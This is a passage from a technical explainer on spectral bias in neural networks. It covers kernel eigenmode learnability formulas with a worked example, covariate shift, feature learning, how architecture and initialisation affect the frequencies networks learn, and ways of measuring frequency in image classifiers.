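where the average is over the input distribution and λ_i is the mode's eigenvalue. Each mode has a mean square of 1, and the product of two different modes averages to zero. A target therefore splits into a sum of v_i φ_i(x), and the energies v_i² add up just as Fourier energies do.

As in the previous section, the error in each mode shrinks during training at a rate proportional to that mode's eigenvalue. When data is limited, the eigenvalue also determines how much of the mode the network can learn, however long it trains.

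### When the modes are waves

The kernel of a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, does not change when both inputs are rotated together. Because of this symmetry, the modes on an evenly covered circle are sines and cosines. On a sphere, they are spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves. For uniformly distributed ±1 inputs, they are the products of inputs described in the first section, and *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the eigenvalue of each product depends only on the product's degree.

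Even in these cases, a lower frequency doesn't always have a larger eigenvalue. The previous section's network without offsets has an eigenvalue of zero at frequency 3 and a positive one at frequency 4. For ±1 inputs, the eigenvalues fall as the degree rises within the odd degrees and within the even degrees, but a degree can have a larger eigenvalue than a lower degree of the opposite parity.

Uneven data change the modes themselves. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) analyses data spread unevenly around a circle and finds that learning time grows with frequency but shrinks as density rises. In one experiment, a network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the low-frequency part of its target where data were sparse, and by then it had already fitted most of the high-frequency part where data were dense. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network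 Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that a bias towards low frequencies still exists with uneven data, but this bias has to be judged against how much data each region has.

For realistic data, *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) proposes that the modes of rotation-invariant kernels are close to Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian data, and that they can be calculated from just the variances and correlations of the inputs. The paper proves this for Gaussian data as the kernel becomes wide, and finds that it predicts the modes well on several real datasets. Where this holds, polynomial degree takes the place of frequency, and a Fourier transform would not split the target into the kernel's modes.

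### The formula and a worked example

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the error of each mode as a function of the number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, later found a simpler derivation and a simpler form. They define the learnability of mode i as

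L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

where κ is the positive number that satisfies

Σ L_i + δ/κ = n.

Learnability is the fraction of the target's coefficient v_i that the learned function recovers, averaged over random training sets. A mode with an eigenvalue far above κ has a learnability near 1, and one far below κ has a learnability near 0. If the training and test answers contain noise with variance ε², the average test error is

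E = n/(n − Σ L_i²) × [Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + ε²].

The bracket is easy to explain. On average the learned function lacks a part (1 − L_i)v_i of each mode, and the noise in the test answers adds ε². The factor in front comes from the luck of the draw. Whatever the kernel can't learn looks like noise at the training points, and fitting it disturbs every coefficient. Simon and colleagues find that the variance of the learned coefficient in mode i is E·L_i²/n. The total error is then

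E = Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + ε² + (E/n) Σ L_i²,

and solving for E gives the formula.

Suppose there are ten strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and a hundred weak modes with eigenvalue 0.01. There are 20 training examples, no ridge and no noise. The equation for κ is

10/(1 + κ) + 100 × 0.01/(0.01 + κ) = 20.

The left side falls as κ rises, so trial and error soon finds κ ≈ 0.083. The strong modes have a learnability of about 0.92 and the weak ones about 0.11, and the factor in front of the bracket is about 1.94. If the target has a total energy of 1, with 90% of it in the strong modes, then

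E ≈ 1.94 × (0.9 × 0.0059 + 0.1 × 0.796) ≈ 0.165.

When only 50% of the target's energy is in the strong modes, the error is about 0.78. A function that always outputs zero would have an error of 1, so training on 20 examples helps little with this second target. With 60 examples, κ falls to about 0.01, the learnabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.50, and the second target's error drops to about 0.30.

Without a ridge, the learnabilities always add up to the number of examples, so a kernel can favour some functions only at the expense of others. In the example, the strong modes account for about 9.2 of the total of 20, and the weak ones for the other 10.8. Simon and colleagues prove this sum rule exactly, but the formula for E assumes without proof that the kernel's features can be replaced with independent Gaussian ones that have the same statistics.

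They tested the formula on networks with four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets were modes on a circle, on a sphere and on ±1 inputs, as well as two-class problems from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The predictions matched the trained networks well in every test, and in one test they still matched reasonably when the layers were 20 units wide.

The law also explains why parity is hard for these networks. With an odd number d of inputs, full parity has the smallest learnability of all 2^(d−1) products of odd degree. The learnabilities of those products sum to at most n, so parity's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1) and its error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². Reducing the error to 0.25 therefore requires training on at least a quarter of all possible inputs.

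### More data and more training

The formula predicts that learning on a high-dimensional sphere happens in stages. Bordelon and colleagues show that with d input dimensions and about d^k examples, the network has learned the modes below degree k, is learning those of degree k, and has learned almost nothing of the higher-degree modes. For d = 100, there are 100 modes of degree 1, about 5,000 of degree 2 and about 170,000 of degree 3. Low frequencies also came first in the regression experiments, but there the order came from the number of training steps rather than the number of examples.

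Simon and colleagues find that stopping training early has nearly the same effect as a ridge, with a training time τ corresponding to δ = n/τ. Early in training, κ is close to 1/τ, so extra examples hardly change the test error. Later, κ is close to κ₀, its value without a ridge, and extra training has little effect. They offer this to explain an earlier finding that image classifiers trained on very different amounts of data have nearly the same test error until the smaller training sets run out of new information. Kernel regression on MNIST reproduced the pattern, and the test-error curves separated at about the predicted time.

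Training on a little data can also give a higher error than training on none. In the worked example, a target made only of weak modes has an error of 1 with no examples and about 1.54 with 20, because kernel regression attributes some of the signal from the weak modes to strong ones and so predicts the wrong function. Simon and colleagues show that, without noise, a little data raises the error on any mode whose eigenvalue is below Σλ_j²/(2(Σλ_j + δ)), which is about 0.46 in the example.

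### Whose energy counts

In the formula, v_i² is the target's energy in mode i. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, sort the modes from largest eigenvalue to smallest and define C(ρ) as the share of the target's energy in the first ρ modes. When the modes are waves and their eigenvalues fall with frequency, C(ρ) is the target's low-frequency share. They show that, with the same kernel and inputs and no noise, if one target has a higher C(ρ) than another at every ρ, it also has a lower test error relative to its total energy for any number of training examples.

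To apply this to real images, they computed the kernel for every pair of images, took the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as modes, and projected the labels onto them. Telling handwritten 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this comparison, because the two tasks use different images, but the separate error formula predicted both learning curves accurately.

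Someone who examines a trained network usually has the learned function and not the target. The theory gives the learned function's energy too. Its average energy in mode i is

L_i² (v_i² + E/n).

For the worked example with 20 examples, this gives:

| Target's energy in strong modes | Test error | Learned function's energy in strong modes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.165 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 94% |
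| 0% | 1.54 | 87% |

In the last row, the target has no energy in the strong modes, yet 87% of the learned function's energy is there, because the kernel fits the target's weak modes largely with strong ones. A high low-frequency share may therefore reflect the kernel more than the target. The three shares are in the right order, but a difference of five percentage points in share corresponds to a nearly fivefold difference in error, and shares from a single training run would scatter around these averages.

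With a ridge, researchers can estimate the test error without measuring the energy in each mode. Simon and colleagues quote a result that the training error is δ²/(n²κ²) times the test error, whatever the target. So a researcher who knows the kernel can multiply the training error by (nκ/δ)² to get the test error. Without a ridge, the training error is zero and this method fails.

They also used the learned energies to predict how steep the learned function is. On a sphere in d dimensions, the function's mean squared slope is the sum over modes of each mode's energy times k(k + d − 2), where k is the mode's degree. For simple targets on spheres of increasing dimension, the learned function was not generally much steeper than the target. This conflicts with the common belief that high-dimensional functions inevitably have steep slopes, which let tiny changes to an input alter the answer.

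### When the test inputs come from elsewhere

All of this assumes that training and test inputs have the same distribution. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) drop that assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*. They consider covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same (as defined in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, 2025).

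Their formula needs one new ingredient, the overlap O_ij, which is the average of φ_i(x)φ_j(x) over the test inputs. In the notation used above, and leaving out noise in the test answers, the error is

E_OOD = Σ_i Σ_j (1 − L_i)v_i (1 − L_j)v_j O_ij + (E/n) Σ_i L_i² O_ii.

Here E is still the error on the training distribution. If the two distributions are the same, O_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

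Under a shift, O_ij is generally not zero for different modes, so the error depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as their squares. This means that even the target's complete energy spectrum is not enough to predict OOD error. Suppose a network has failed to learn 0.3cos(2πx) + 0.3cos(4πx). Over uniform inputs the error is 0.09. Near x = 0 both cosines are close to 1, so the error there is about 0.6² = 0.36. If the second coefficient were −0.3, the energies and the uniform error would be the same, but the two missing terms would nearly cancel near x = 0, leaving almost no error there.

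So a shift can also reduce test error. Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 images of 8s and 9s, kept the training distribution uniform, and searched for the test distributions with the lowest and highest predicted errors. Networks with 2,000 units per layer had errors close to the predictions for both. The helpful shifts are less impressive than they sound, because the search gradually moved weight to images where the learned function was already accurate. If it ran long enough, it put most of the weight around a single image.

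Their search over training distributions is more useful. With 30 training examples and a uniform test distribution, choosing typical-looking digits gave a lower error than choosing at random. But a distribution chosen for a small training set could do worse than the original distribution with more examples.

A linear example shows the same trade-off. The target depends on 60 input directions, mostly on the first 40. With fewer than 60 training examples, inputs that vary only in those 40 directions give a lower error than inputs that vary in all 60. But some error remains however many examples are added, because the training data contain no information about the other 20 directions.

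Canatar and colleagues took a kernel built from the waves cos(kπx) and sin(kπx), for k from 1 to N, and a smooth periodic target. About N examples were enough to recover the target when the training inputs covered the whole range of interest, but extrapolating from a narrower interval took about 250N. On a short interval, many different combinations of waves look almost the same, so some of the kernel's eigenvalues are practically zero there. Every function this kernel can learn has all its energy at or below frequency N, so a low-frequency share with that cutoff would be 100% whether the extrapolation succeeded or failed.

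The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) provides some reassurance by reaching earlier covariate-shift results for linear models through a different derivation. A more serious limitation for neural networks is that the theory applies only while the kernel stays fixed, as Canatar and colleagues acknowledge.

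### Networks that build their own kernel

Most useful networks learn features, meaning that their hidden layers come to respond to patterns that help with the task. Their kernel changes as they do so. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a simplified model of this process. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Let z be the list of numbers that the current layer outputs for an input, and y the label, shifted so that it averages zero. Compute the average of yz and the average of the table y·zzᵀ over the training data.
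2. Keep the direction of the first average and the eigenvectors of the table whose eigenvalues are largest in size. Along these eigenvectors, the square of the layer's activity correlates most strongly with the label.
3. Discard the other directions, mix the remaining ones at random and pass them through a nonlinear function. The result is the z for the next layer.

The procedure approximates the early training of a network whose starting weights are tiny, especially in the later layers. Each repetition produces a new kernel that depends on the labels, whereas the NTK of an infinitely wide network is fixed before any labels are used. "Low-degree" here refers to the current layer's outputs, so a target may be high-degree in the original inputs but low-degree in the features that earlier layers have built.

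Dandi and colleagues describe a case where this makes a large difference to the number of examples needed. The input is d random Gaussian numbers. About √d hidden features are each quadratic in the input, a second-level feature is quadratic in those, and the label is a smooth function of the second-level feature. The target therefore has degree 4 or more in the input, and a fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples to beat guessing. The layered procedure finds the first features with about d^2.5 examples, which leaves a much smaller quadratic problem. For d = 100, that is roughly 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. In simulations with d from 80 to 140, the error dropped at about the predicted number of examples, just as the hidden features became visible in the table's eigenvectors.

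The flower-shaped curve in the previous section was a small example of this, because its target oscillated quickly along the curve but slowly in the plane. The researchers supplied the helpful coordinates in that case, but here the network has to find them. If it does, an estimate based on the target's low-frequency share in the original inputs can greatly overstate how many examples the network needs.

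The evidence from real images is encouraging but limited. On the task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, the procedure beat kernels with fixed random features. With little data it also matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent, but gradient descent did better with more data and longer training. The procedure's first-layer filters picked out colours and edges, as those of ordinary image networks do. The theory predicts how many examples each feature needs before it stands out from sampling noise, and the features appeared at close to those numbers. Dandi and colleagues present the procedure as a way to understand training and don't claim that it competes with gradient descent.

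The procedure leaves out the effect of later layers on earlier ones. A feature may raise the label in some examples and lower it in others, so that its average correlation is zero and the procedure discards it. In *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) add a pass from the top layer down, which weights each example by how sensitive the output is to the layer above. If that layer already separates the two kinds of example, the weighting stops them from cancelling. They prove that, in a model with several hidden directions, this recovers directions that do not show up in the original table. It also improved accuracy on animals and vehicles for networks of the same width. A feature can therefore be undetectable in a layer's low-degree statistics but still learnable by a network that trains all its layers together.

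## Networks with random weights: is the bias in the architecture or in the training?

In one of the kernel examples, most of the learned function's energy reflected the kernel rather than the target. Ordinary networks have no fixed kernel, but their architecture, meaning the kind of units they have and how these connect, could have a similar effect. If a trained network has a high low-frequency share, it may have learned a slowly varying function from the data, or it may have computed one regardless of the data. Measuring the share while the weights are still random helps to distinguish these two explanations.

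### Measuring an untrained network

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured many architectures this way, mostly with networks that had two inputs and one output. For each network, they did the following:

1. They drew every offset at random between −1 and 1 and every weight between −s and s, where s = α√(6/(n_in + n_out)). Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer, and α = 1 gives a common starting size.
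2. They evaluated the network on a 64-by-64 grid, with both inputs running from −1 to 1.
3. They took the DFT of the outputs and computed an average frequency, C = Σ |c(k)|·‖k‖ / Σ |c(k)|, where k is a pair of frequencies, one for each input, and ‖k‖ is its length.

The Fourier complexity, C, weights each frequency by the height of its wave rather than by its energy. For the first section's example, sin(2πx) + 0.5 sin(20πx), C is 4, while the energy-weighted mean frequency is 2.8. Small, fast ripples therefore count for more in C than in the low-frequency share. A mixture of low and high frequencies can also have the same C as a function with only medium ones. This ambiguity didn't matter for the random networks, because their spectra each had a single peak, but it could for trained networks.

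These functions don't necessarily match at opposite edges of the grid, so the DFT could have added false high frequencies. Teney and colleagues repeated the measurements with Chebyshev polynomials, which don't need matching edges, and with Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression, which measures how repetitive the outputs are. All the measures agreed closely, so edge effects probably don't explain the differences between architectures.

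| Component | Frequency of the random network |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low for one to six layers and for weights up to ten times the usual size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU units (variants of ReLU) | Low, but rises slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian (bell-shaped) and sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | No longer depends on weight size |
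| Residual connections | Stays near the lowest level with all units |
| Gating | Rises, even with ReLU units |
| More units per layer | Doesn't change |

The effect of weight size depends on the activation function, the function each unit applies to its weighted inputs. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output without changing its shape, but it makes a tanh unit's step steeper and a sine unit oscillate twice as fast. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard spread before they reach the units, which cancels the effect of large weights. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the nonlinear functions. Gating multiplies two sets of activations together, and products oscillate faster than their factors.

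Almost every random ReLU network had low complexity. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' argument that fast oscillations need finely tuned weights, which random sampling is very unlikely to produce.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency, whose weights directly set the height and phase of each wave in its output. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. When trained with gradient descent, it could fit the training points perfectly, but its predictions elsewhere were essentially random. So gradient descent alone doesn't produce good generalisation.

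Evidence also comes from training without gradients. Chiang and colleagues found that networks with randomly sampled weights generalise if they happen to fit the training data. *Neural Redshift* reproduces this result with a different loss, but does not reproduce it with the network that has no frequency preference. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites later work that reaches a similar conclusion for noise-free data that the network can represent exactly.

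### Untrained language models

To test transformers, Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, random weights and one random token (a word or piece of a word). They then let it add 100 tokens, always taking the most probable next one. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the LZ complexity of the sequences.

The sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing GPT-2's GELU units with ReLUs made them more repetitive, while SELU, tanh or sine units made them less repetitive. Larger activations also reduced the repetition, and more layers widened the differences between unit types. This resembles the pattern in small networks. A function that hardly reacts to changes in the text should keep producing the same tokens, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the compressibility of those tokens rather than the function's Fourier spectrum. A later section covers random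 transformers with yes/no inputs, which allow a more direct measurement.

### What remains after training

In another experiment, networks learned to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels, taking each pixel's position as input. ReLU networks filled the gaps smoothly, while tanh, Gaussian and sine networks with large starting weights filled them with high-frequency patterns.

Teney and colleagues then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks returned to the low complexity they started with, so the fine detail in their learned functions had depended on the arrangement of the weights. The other networks kept some of the complexity they had gained, which suggests that larger weights accounted for part of it.

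They also used targets with adjustable frequency. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether their sum modulo M fell in the lower half of the possible remainders. A smaller M makes the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks generalised for M = 10 but not for 7 or 4, although they could fit the training data perfectly. With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, multiplying each unit's input by a larger constant raises the network's frequency, and some of these networks generalised on all three tasks. The best constant was larger for the faster targets. Some kinds of unit failed at every setting, so having roughly the right frequency wasn't enough for a network to generalise.

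The same constant affected out-of-distribution generalisation. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band whose brightness tracked the digit's value in 97% of the training data. In the test images, either the digit or the band was random. Networks with a small constant started with low-frequency, low-complexity functions and relied on the band, an easier clue that stopped working when the test data changed. Accuracy on the digit was best at an intermediate constant and fell again at larger ones.

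### Starting a network at high frequency

These comparisons changed the activation function or the size of the weights. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022) kept the architecture fixed and changed the function the network computed before training.

In one experiment, the training points came from sin(πx) and were one unit apart, which gives two points per cycle. No slower wave fits those points. A ReLU network starting from ordinary random weights learned sin(πx). A ReLU network trained first on sin(10πx) and then on the points added sin(πx) and reached zero training error, but it also kept sin(10πx).

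The fast wave could easily survive training in this example because it has the same value at every training point, like the ripple on the tenths in the first section. Gradient descent therefore had no error to reduce by removing it.

For images, nine well-known architectures were trained on randomly shuffled labels, then on the correct ones. For comparison, the same architectures were trained on the correct labels from random weights. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, but the high-frequency start produced by the shuffled labels lowered test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet fell from 86.7% to 80.9%, ResNet-50 from 87.2% to 62.7% and ConvMixer from 86.7% to 49.3%. The drops for the other six were between DenseNet's and ConvMixer's. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ResNet-18 fell from 66.9% to 49.2%.

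Ramasinghe and colleagues changed the starting point but kept the architecture, the data and the final training accuracy the same, so the starting point must have caused the drop. This is better causal evidence than a correlation across trained models, where more data or a better architecture could have caused both a higher low-frequency share and better test accuracy.

It is less certain that the frequency of the starting function was responsible, because training on random labels changes a network in many ways. For the image networks, the only check on frequency was how steeply the output changes with the pixels, and a steeper slope can also come from larger outputs at the same frequencies. The one-dimensional experiment is more convincing on this point because the added wave is still visible in the final spectrum.

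Starting with low frequencies doesn't guarantee a smooth result either. A network with Gaussian units, first trained to output a constant, still developed fast oscillations when it was then trained on sparse points, while one that started with small random weights did not. Ramasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to learning speed, because low frequencies had a smaller speed advantage over high ones in the first network.

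### Can training undo a bad start?

*Neural Redshift* argues that the architecture determines the complexity of both the starting function and the final one, and that the first doesn't cause the second. As evidence, it reports preliminary experiments in which networks learned fast waves and then slower ones. Tanh networks kept high frequencies for longer than ReLU networks, but both eventually lost them. Teney and colleagues suspect that Ramasinghe and colleagues stopped training too soon.

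More training doesn't always remove the effect of the starting weights, however. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with starting weights of different sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), small steps and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across those sizes, although training accuracy was above 99.5% in every case. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the spread. Switching to Adam reduced it to 4.3 points. A standard recipe with larger steps, momentum, altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights removed it, and test accuracy rose to 94.2%.

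These networks normalise their activations, which should largely cancel the effect of weight size on the starting function. The experiment therefore tests whether the effects of the starting weights last, and provides little evidence about the starting function's frequency.

Two other papers start with networks trained on random labels, as Ramasinghe and colleagues did. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) found the same harm with plain SGD, but the networks recovered when training included a penalty on large weights or altered copies of the images. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) explains that under plain SGD the weights stop moving once the training loss is zero, because both the gradient and its random variation vanish. Adding noise to the labels kept the weights moving, and a network that started at 48% test accuracy came within 1% of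 the accuracy reached by normal training.

The starting function can cause poor generalisation, but mostly in plain training, where nothing removes it. Ramasinghe and colleagues deliberately trained without altered images, so the large drops they found probably overstate the effect in ordinary practice. The activation function has a more lasting effect because it stays in place throughout training.

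### Learning the activation function

If the architecture is the source of the bias, a different activation function should help on tasks that suit ReLU networks badly. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning an activation function for each dataset. They represented the function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained a new network with the points fixed, then adjusted the points to reduce the error on held-out examples. Finally, they trained a network from scratch in the usual way with the learned function.

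They measured complexity by total variation, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the output along a straight line between two training examples, averaged over many such lines. This measure closely tracked the Fourier complexity in a large set of tanh networks, but its values can't be compared between datasets.

For image classification, the learned functions brought very little improvement. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which is already popular. The results changed when the network had to output the class as a single number, with the ten classes evenly spaced from −1 to 1. These are the test accuracies for networks with four hidden layers, after rounding each output to the nearest class:

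| Images | ReLU | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The networks with learned activation functions had higher total variation than the ReLU networks. Accuracy rose with complexity on these regression tasks, but not on the classification tasks. On SVHN, however, ReLU and learned activation functions gave different accuracies at the same complexity, so some of the gain came from something other than complexity. The learned activation functions also didn't always transfer to other datasets. The one learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST to 57.6%.

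Another test used 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly. ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Using a separate function for each input column worked better still. The best complexity varied between datasets. For credit-card defaults, accuracy was highest at low complexity, and ReLUs did quite well. For Californian house prices, the best complexity was higher, and the learned functions helped more.

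The third task used images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and during training both indicated the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone and performed at chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for the photographs shifted the network towards them, but with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The search for this function used held-out images in which only the photograph was informative, so the function was selected using information about the test conditions. Learned activation functions also sped up modular addition about tenfold, as discussed in its own section below.

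### Is low frequency good in itself?

In regression, Ramasinghe and colleagues count a network as generalising well if its output is smooth and fits the training points. By this definition, a fast-varying solution generalises badly even if the target varies fast, so only their image experiments can test whether low frequency helps generalisation.

*Neural Redshift* proposes instead that the closer an architecture's complexity after training is to the target's, the better it should generalise. The results on remainders and on tables support this, but it is too strong as a general law, since some activation functions failed on the remainder tasks at every setting. It is also hard to use for prediction, because we usually don't know how far training shifts an architecture's complexity.

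The two positions lead to much the same advice when nothing is known about the target, since *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* accepts that simple functions are a good guess on average. They differ on targets known to vary quickly, and for those the evidence favours matching the network's bias to the target.

The best amount of smoothness varies even among tasks that all use photographs. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) took CLIP models already trained on captioned images and trained them further with activation functions of adjustable smoothness. Smoother functions raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set from 90.2% to 92.3%, but lowered its accuracy from 41% to 27% under a standard attack that makes tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. On a test set of wildlife photographs that differed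 from the training data, a ResNet-101's score rose from 27.5 to 30.9 with a little smoothing and fell back to 27.8 with more.

Chang and colleagues measure simplicity by comparing sensitivity to low and high image frequencies, so their results don't directly concern the frequencies of the function itself. They also criticise total variation, because a simple function with large outputs can score as high as a complex one with small outputs. The low-frequency share avoids this problem by dividing by the total energy.

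### What to compare the share with

A trained network's low-frequency share of 95% is hard to interpret on its own. If copies of the network with random weights average 99%, training has raised the proportion of high-frequency energy, and if they average 60%, training has lowered it. If the target function's share is 80%, the trained network has too little of its energy at high frequencies, however well it does on the training data.

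A report of a trained network's low-frequency share should therefore include the average share for several randomly initialised copies of the same architecture, and the target function's share where that is known. All of these measurements need the same inputs, grid and cutoff, and the random copies need the same weight sizes that the trained network had at initialisation. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also shows how much of the change in share during training comes from weight sizes alone.

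A network can have the same low-frequency share as the target without having learned it. For example, cos(2πx) has the same share as sin(2πx) at every cutoff, but as a prediction of sin(2πx) it has twice the mean squared error of a function that always outputs zero. For images and text, the target's full spectrum is usually unknown, so the random copies may be the only comparison available.

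## Image classifiers: smooth within a class, sharp between classes

A full Fourier transform is even less feasible for CIFAR-10 photographs than for MNIST digits. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the learned function has 3,072 inputs. A grid with just two values for each input would have 2^3072 points, a number with 925 digits.

Evaluating the network on such a grid wouldn't help much even if it were possible. Almost every point on the grid is an image of coloured static, so the low-frequency share would mostly describe how the network behaves on static. Researchers therefore measure the function on photographs, near them, or along lines between them.

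Xu and colleagues' two shortcuts, projecting the images onto one direction and blurring the outputs, use only the images in the dataset. With both shortcuts, low frequencies converged first on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and blurring showed the same order for VGG16, a large image network. But Zhang, Xiong and Wu object in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs* (2020) that data points are so sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions that a Fourier sum over them can't be very accurate.

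### Adding a wave to the labels

Rahaman and colleagues avoided computing a spectrum by adding a wave of chosen frequency to the training labels. They labelled two kinds of MNIST digit 0 and 1, then added β sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where β is the height of the wave, k sets its frequency, and ‖x‖ is the length of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. They trained a network on these noisy labels and tested it on other images with clean labels.

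Low-frequency noise made the test results worse. With high-frequency noise, the error on clean labels fell early in training, then rose as the network fitted the noise. Making the high-frequency noise stronger barely changed this minimum error. The network learned low-frequency noise together with the digits but learned high-frequency noise later, so stopping early would protect it only from high-frequency noise.

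Their second experiment produced a spectrum using a Gaussian kernel instead of a Fourier transform. The kernel measures the similarity of two images, which falls as the distance between them grows. They split the network's outputs on the MNIST images into the kernel's eigenfunctions and sorted these from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Eigenfunctions later in the list vary more rapidly, so position in the list can stand in for frequency. The added noise grew with the square of that position.

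After about 200 training steps, the network's spectrum matched the clean labels' spectrum, and its error on the clean labels was at its lowest. It then learned the noise, starting with the lower-frequency components. Rahaman and colleagues measured this error on the training images, so the experiment is evidence about the order in which the network learns, but not about how well it performs on new images.

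### Label smoothing with ten classes

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues adapted the added wave to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A CIFAR-10 label is a list of ten probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing, a common training technique, takes part of this probability and divides it equally among all the classes. They made the amount of smoothing a wave that depends on the image X:

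S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf(‖X‖ − average of ‖X‖))), with α between 0 and 0.5,

smoothed label = (1 − S(X)) × original label + S(X)/10 for every class.

For example, an image with S = 0.5 gets a label of 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each of the others. At f = 0.04, the smoothing completes one cycle each time the image's length increases by 25.

They trained networks on the smoothed labels and computed two losses on 10,000 validation images, one against the original labels and one against the smoothed ones. The difference is called noise fitting:

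noise fitting = clean validation loss − noisy validation loss.

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gives each class, weighted by the label. For an image with S = 0.5, a network that ignores the wave and gives 99.1% to the correct class and 0.1% to each of the others has a clean loss of about 0.01 and a noisy loss of about 3.11, so noise fitting is −3.10. If the network reproduces the smoothed label exactly, the losses are 0.60 and 1.68, and noise fitting is −1.08. Noise fitting therefore falls as the network grows confident and rises when it starts to follow the wave. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared networks by their lowest noise fitting during training. A higher minimum means that the network learned the wave more readily.

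All six architectures tested learned low frequencies first. They fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but failed to fit those of high enough frequency within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more easily, and a stronger penalty on large weights delayed the learning of high frequencies.

They also used waves that oscillated along one chosen direction, such as a striped pattern with a known image frequency. Networks fitted these waves most easily when the stripes were broad (a low but non-zero image frequency). This could be because photographs vary most in those directions or because the networks are convolutional, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

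The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every point on the graphs required training a network from scratch. Ten frequencies for six architectures would take 60 training runs. The method can't measure an already trained network, and because it changes the labels, it is a poor way to study the effects of the training data. It also measures which functions a network learns easily, rather than the spectrum of the function it has learned.

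### Straight paths between photographs

Their second method works on any trained network:

1. Pick pairs of validation images at random. For CIFAR-10 they used 200 pairs from each class and 200 from each of the 45 combinations of two classes. For ImageNet they used 50 pairs from each of the 1,000 classes and 1,000 pairs from different classes.
2. Blend each pair, X_λ = λX₁ + (1 − λ)X₀, with λ going from 0 to 1. Keep the distance between neighbouring blends constant, which typically gives 50 to 100 images per path.
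3. Run the network on every image in the path and record its probability for each class.
4. Take the DFT of each class's probabilities along the path, and average the magnitudes of the coefficients over the classes.
5. Divide the total magnitude above a frequency of 0.05 by the total over all frequencies. Average this fraction over the within-class paths and over the between-class paths separately.

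A frequency of 0.05 is one cycle every 20 images. Neighbouring images were 1 unit apart for CIFAR-10 and 7 units apart for ImageNet, so the cutoff corresponds to a different function frequency for each dataset, and the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The fraction also uses magnitudes rather than energies.

To check the method, they applied it to the smoothed labels themselves, whose frequency they knew. The measured fraction rose with the frequency of the wave, as expected. But some networks trained on faster waves had smoother outputs than those trained on slower ones, because they had failed to learn the wave. So a smooth learned function can also mean that the network hasn't learned a rapidly varying target.

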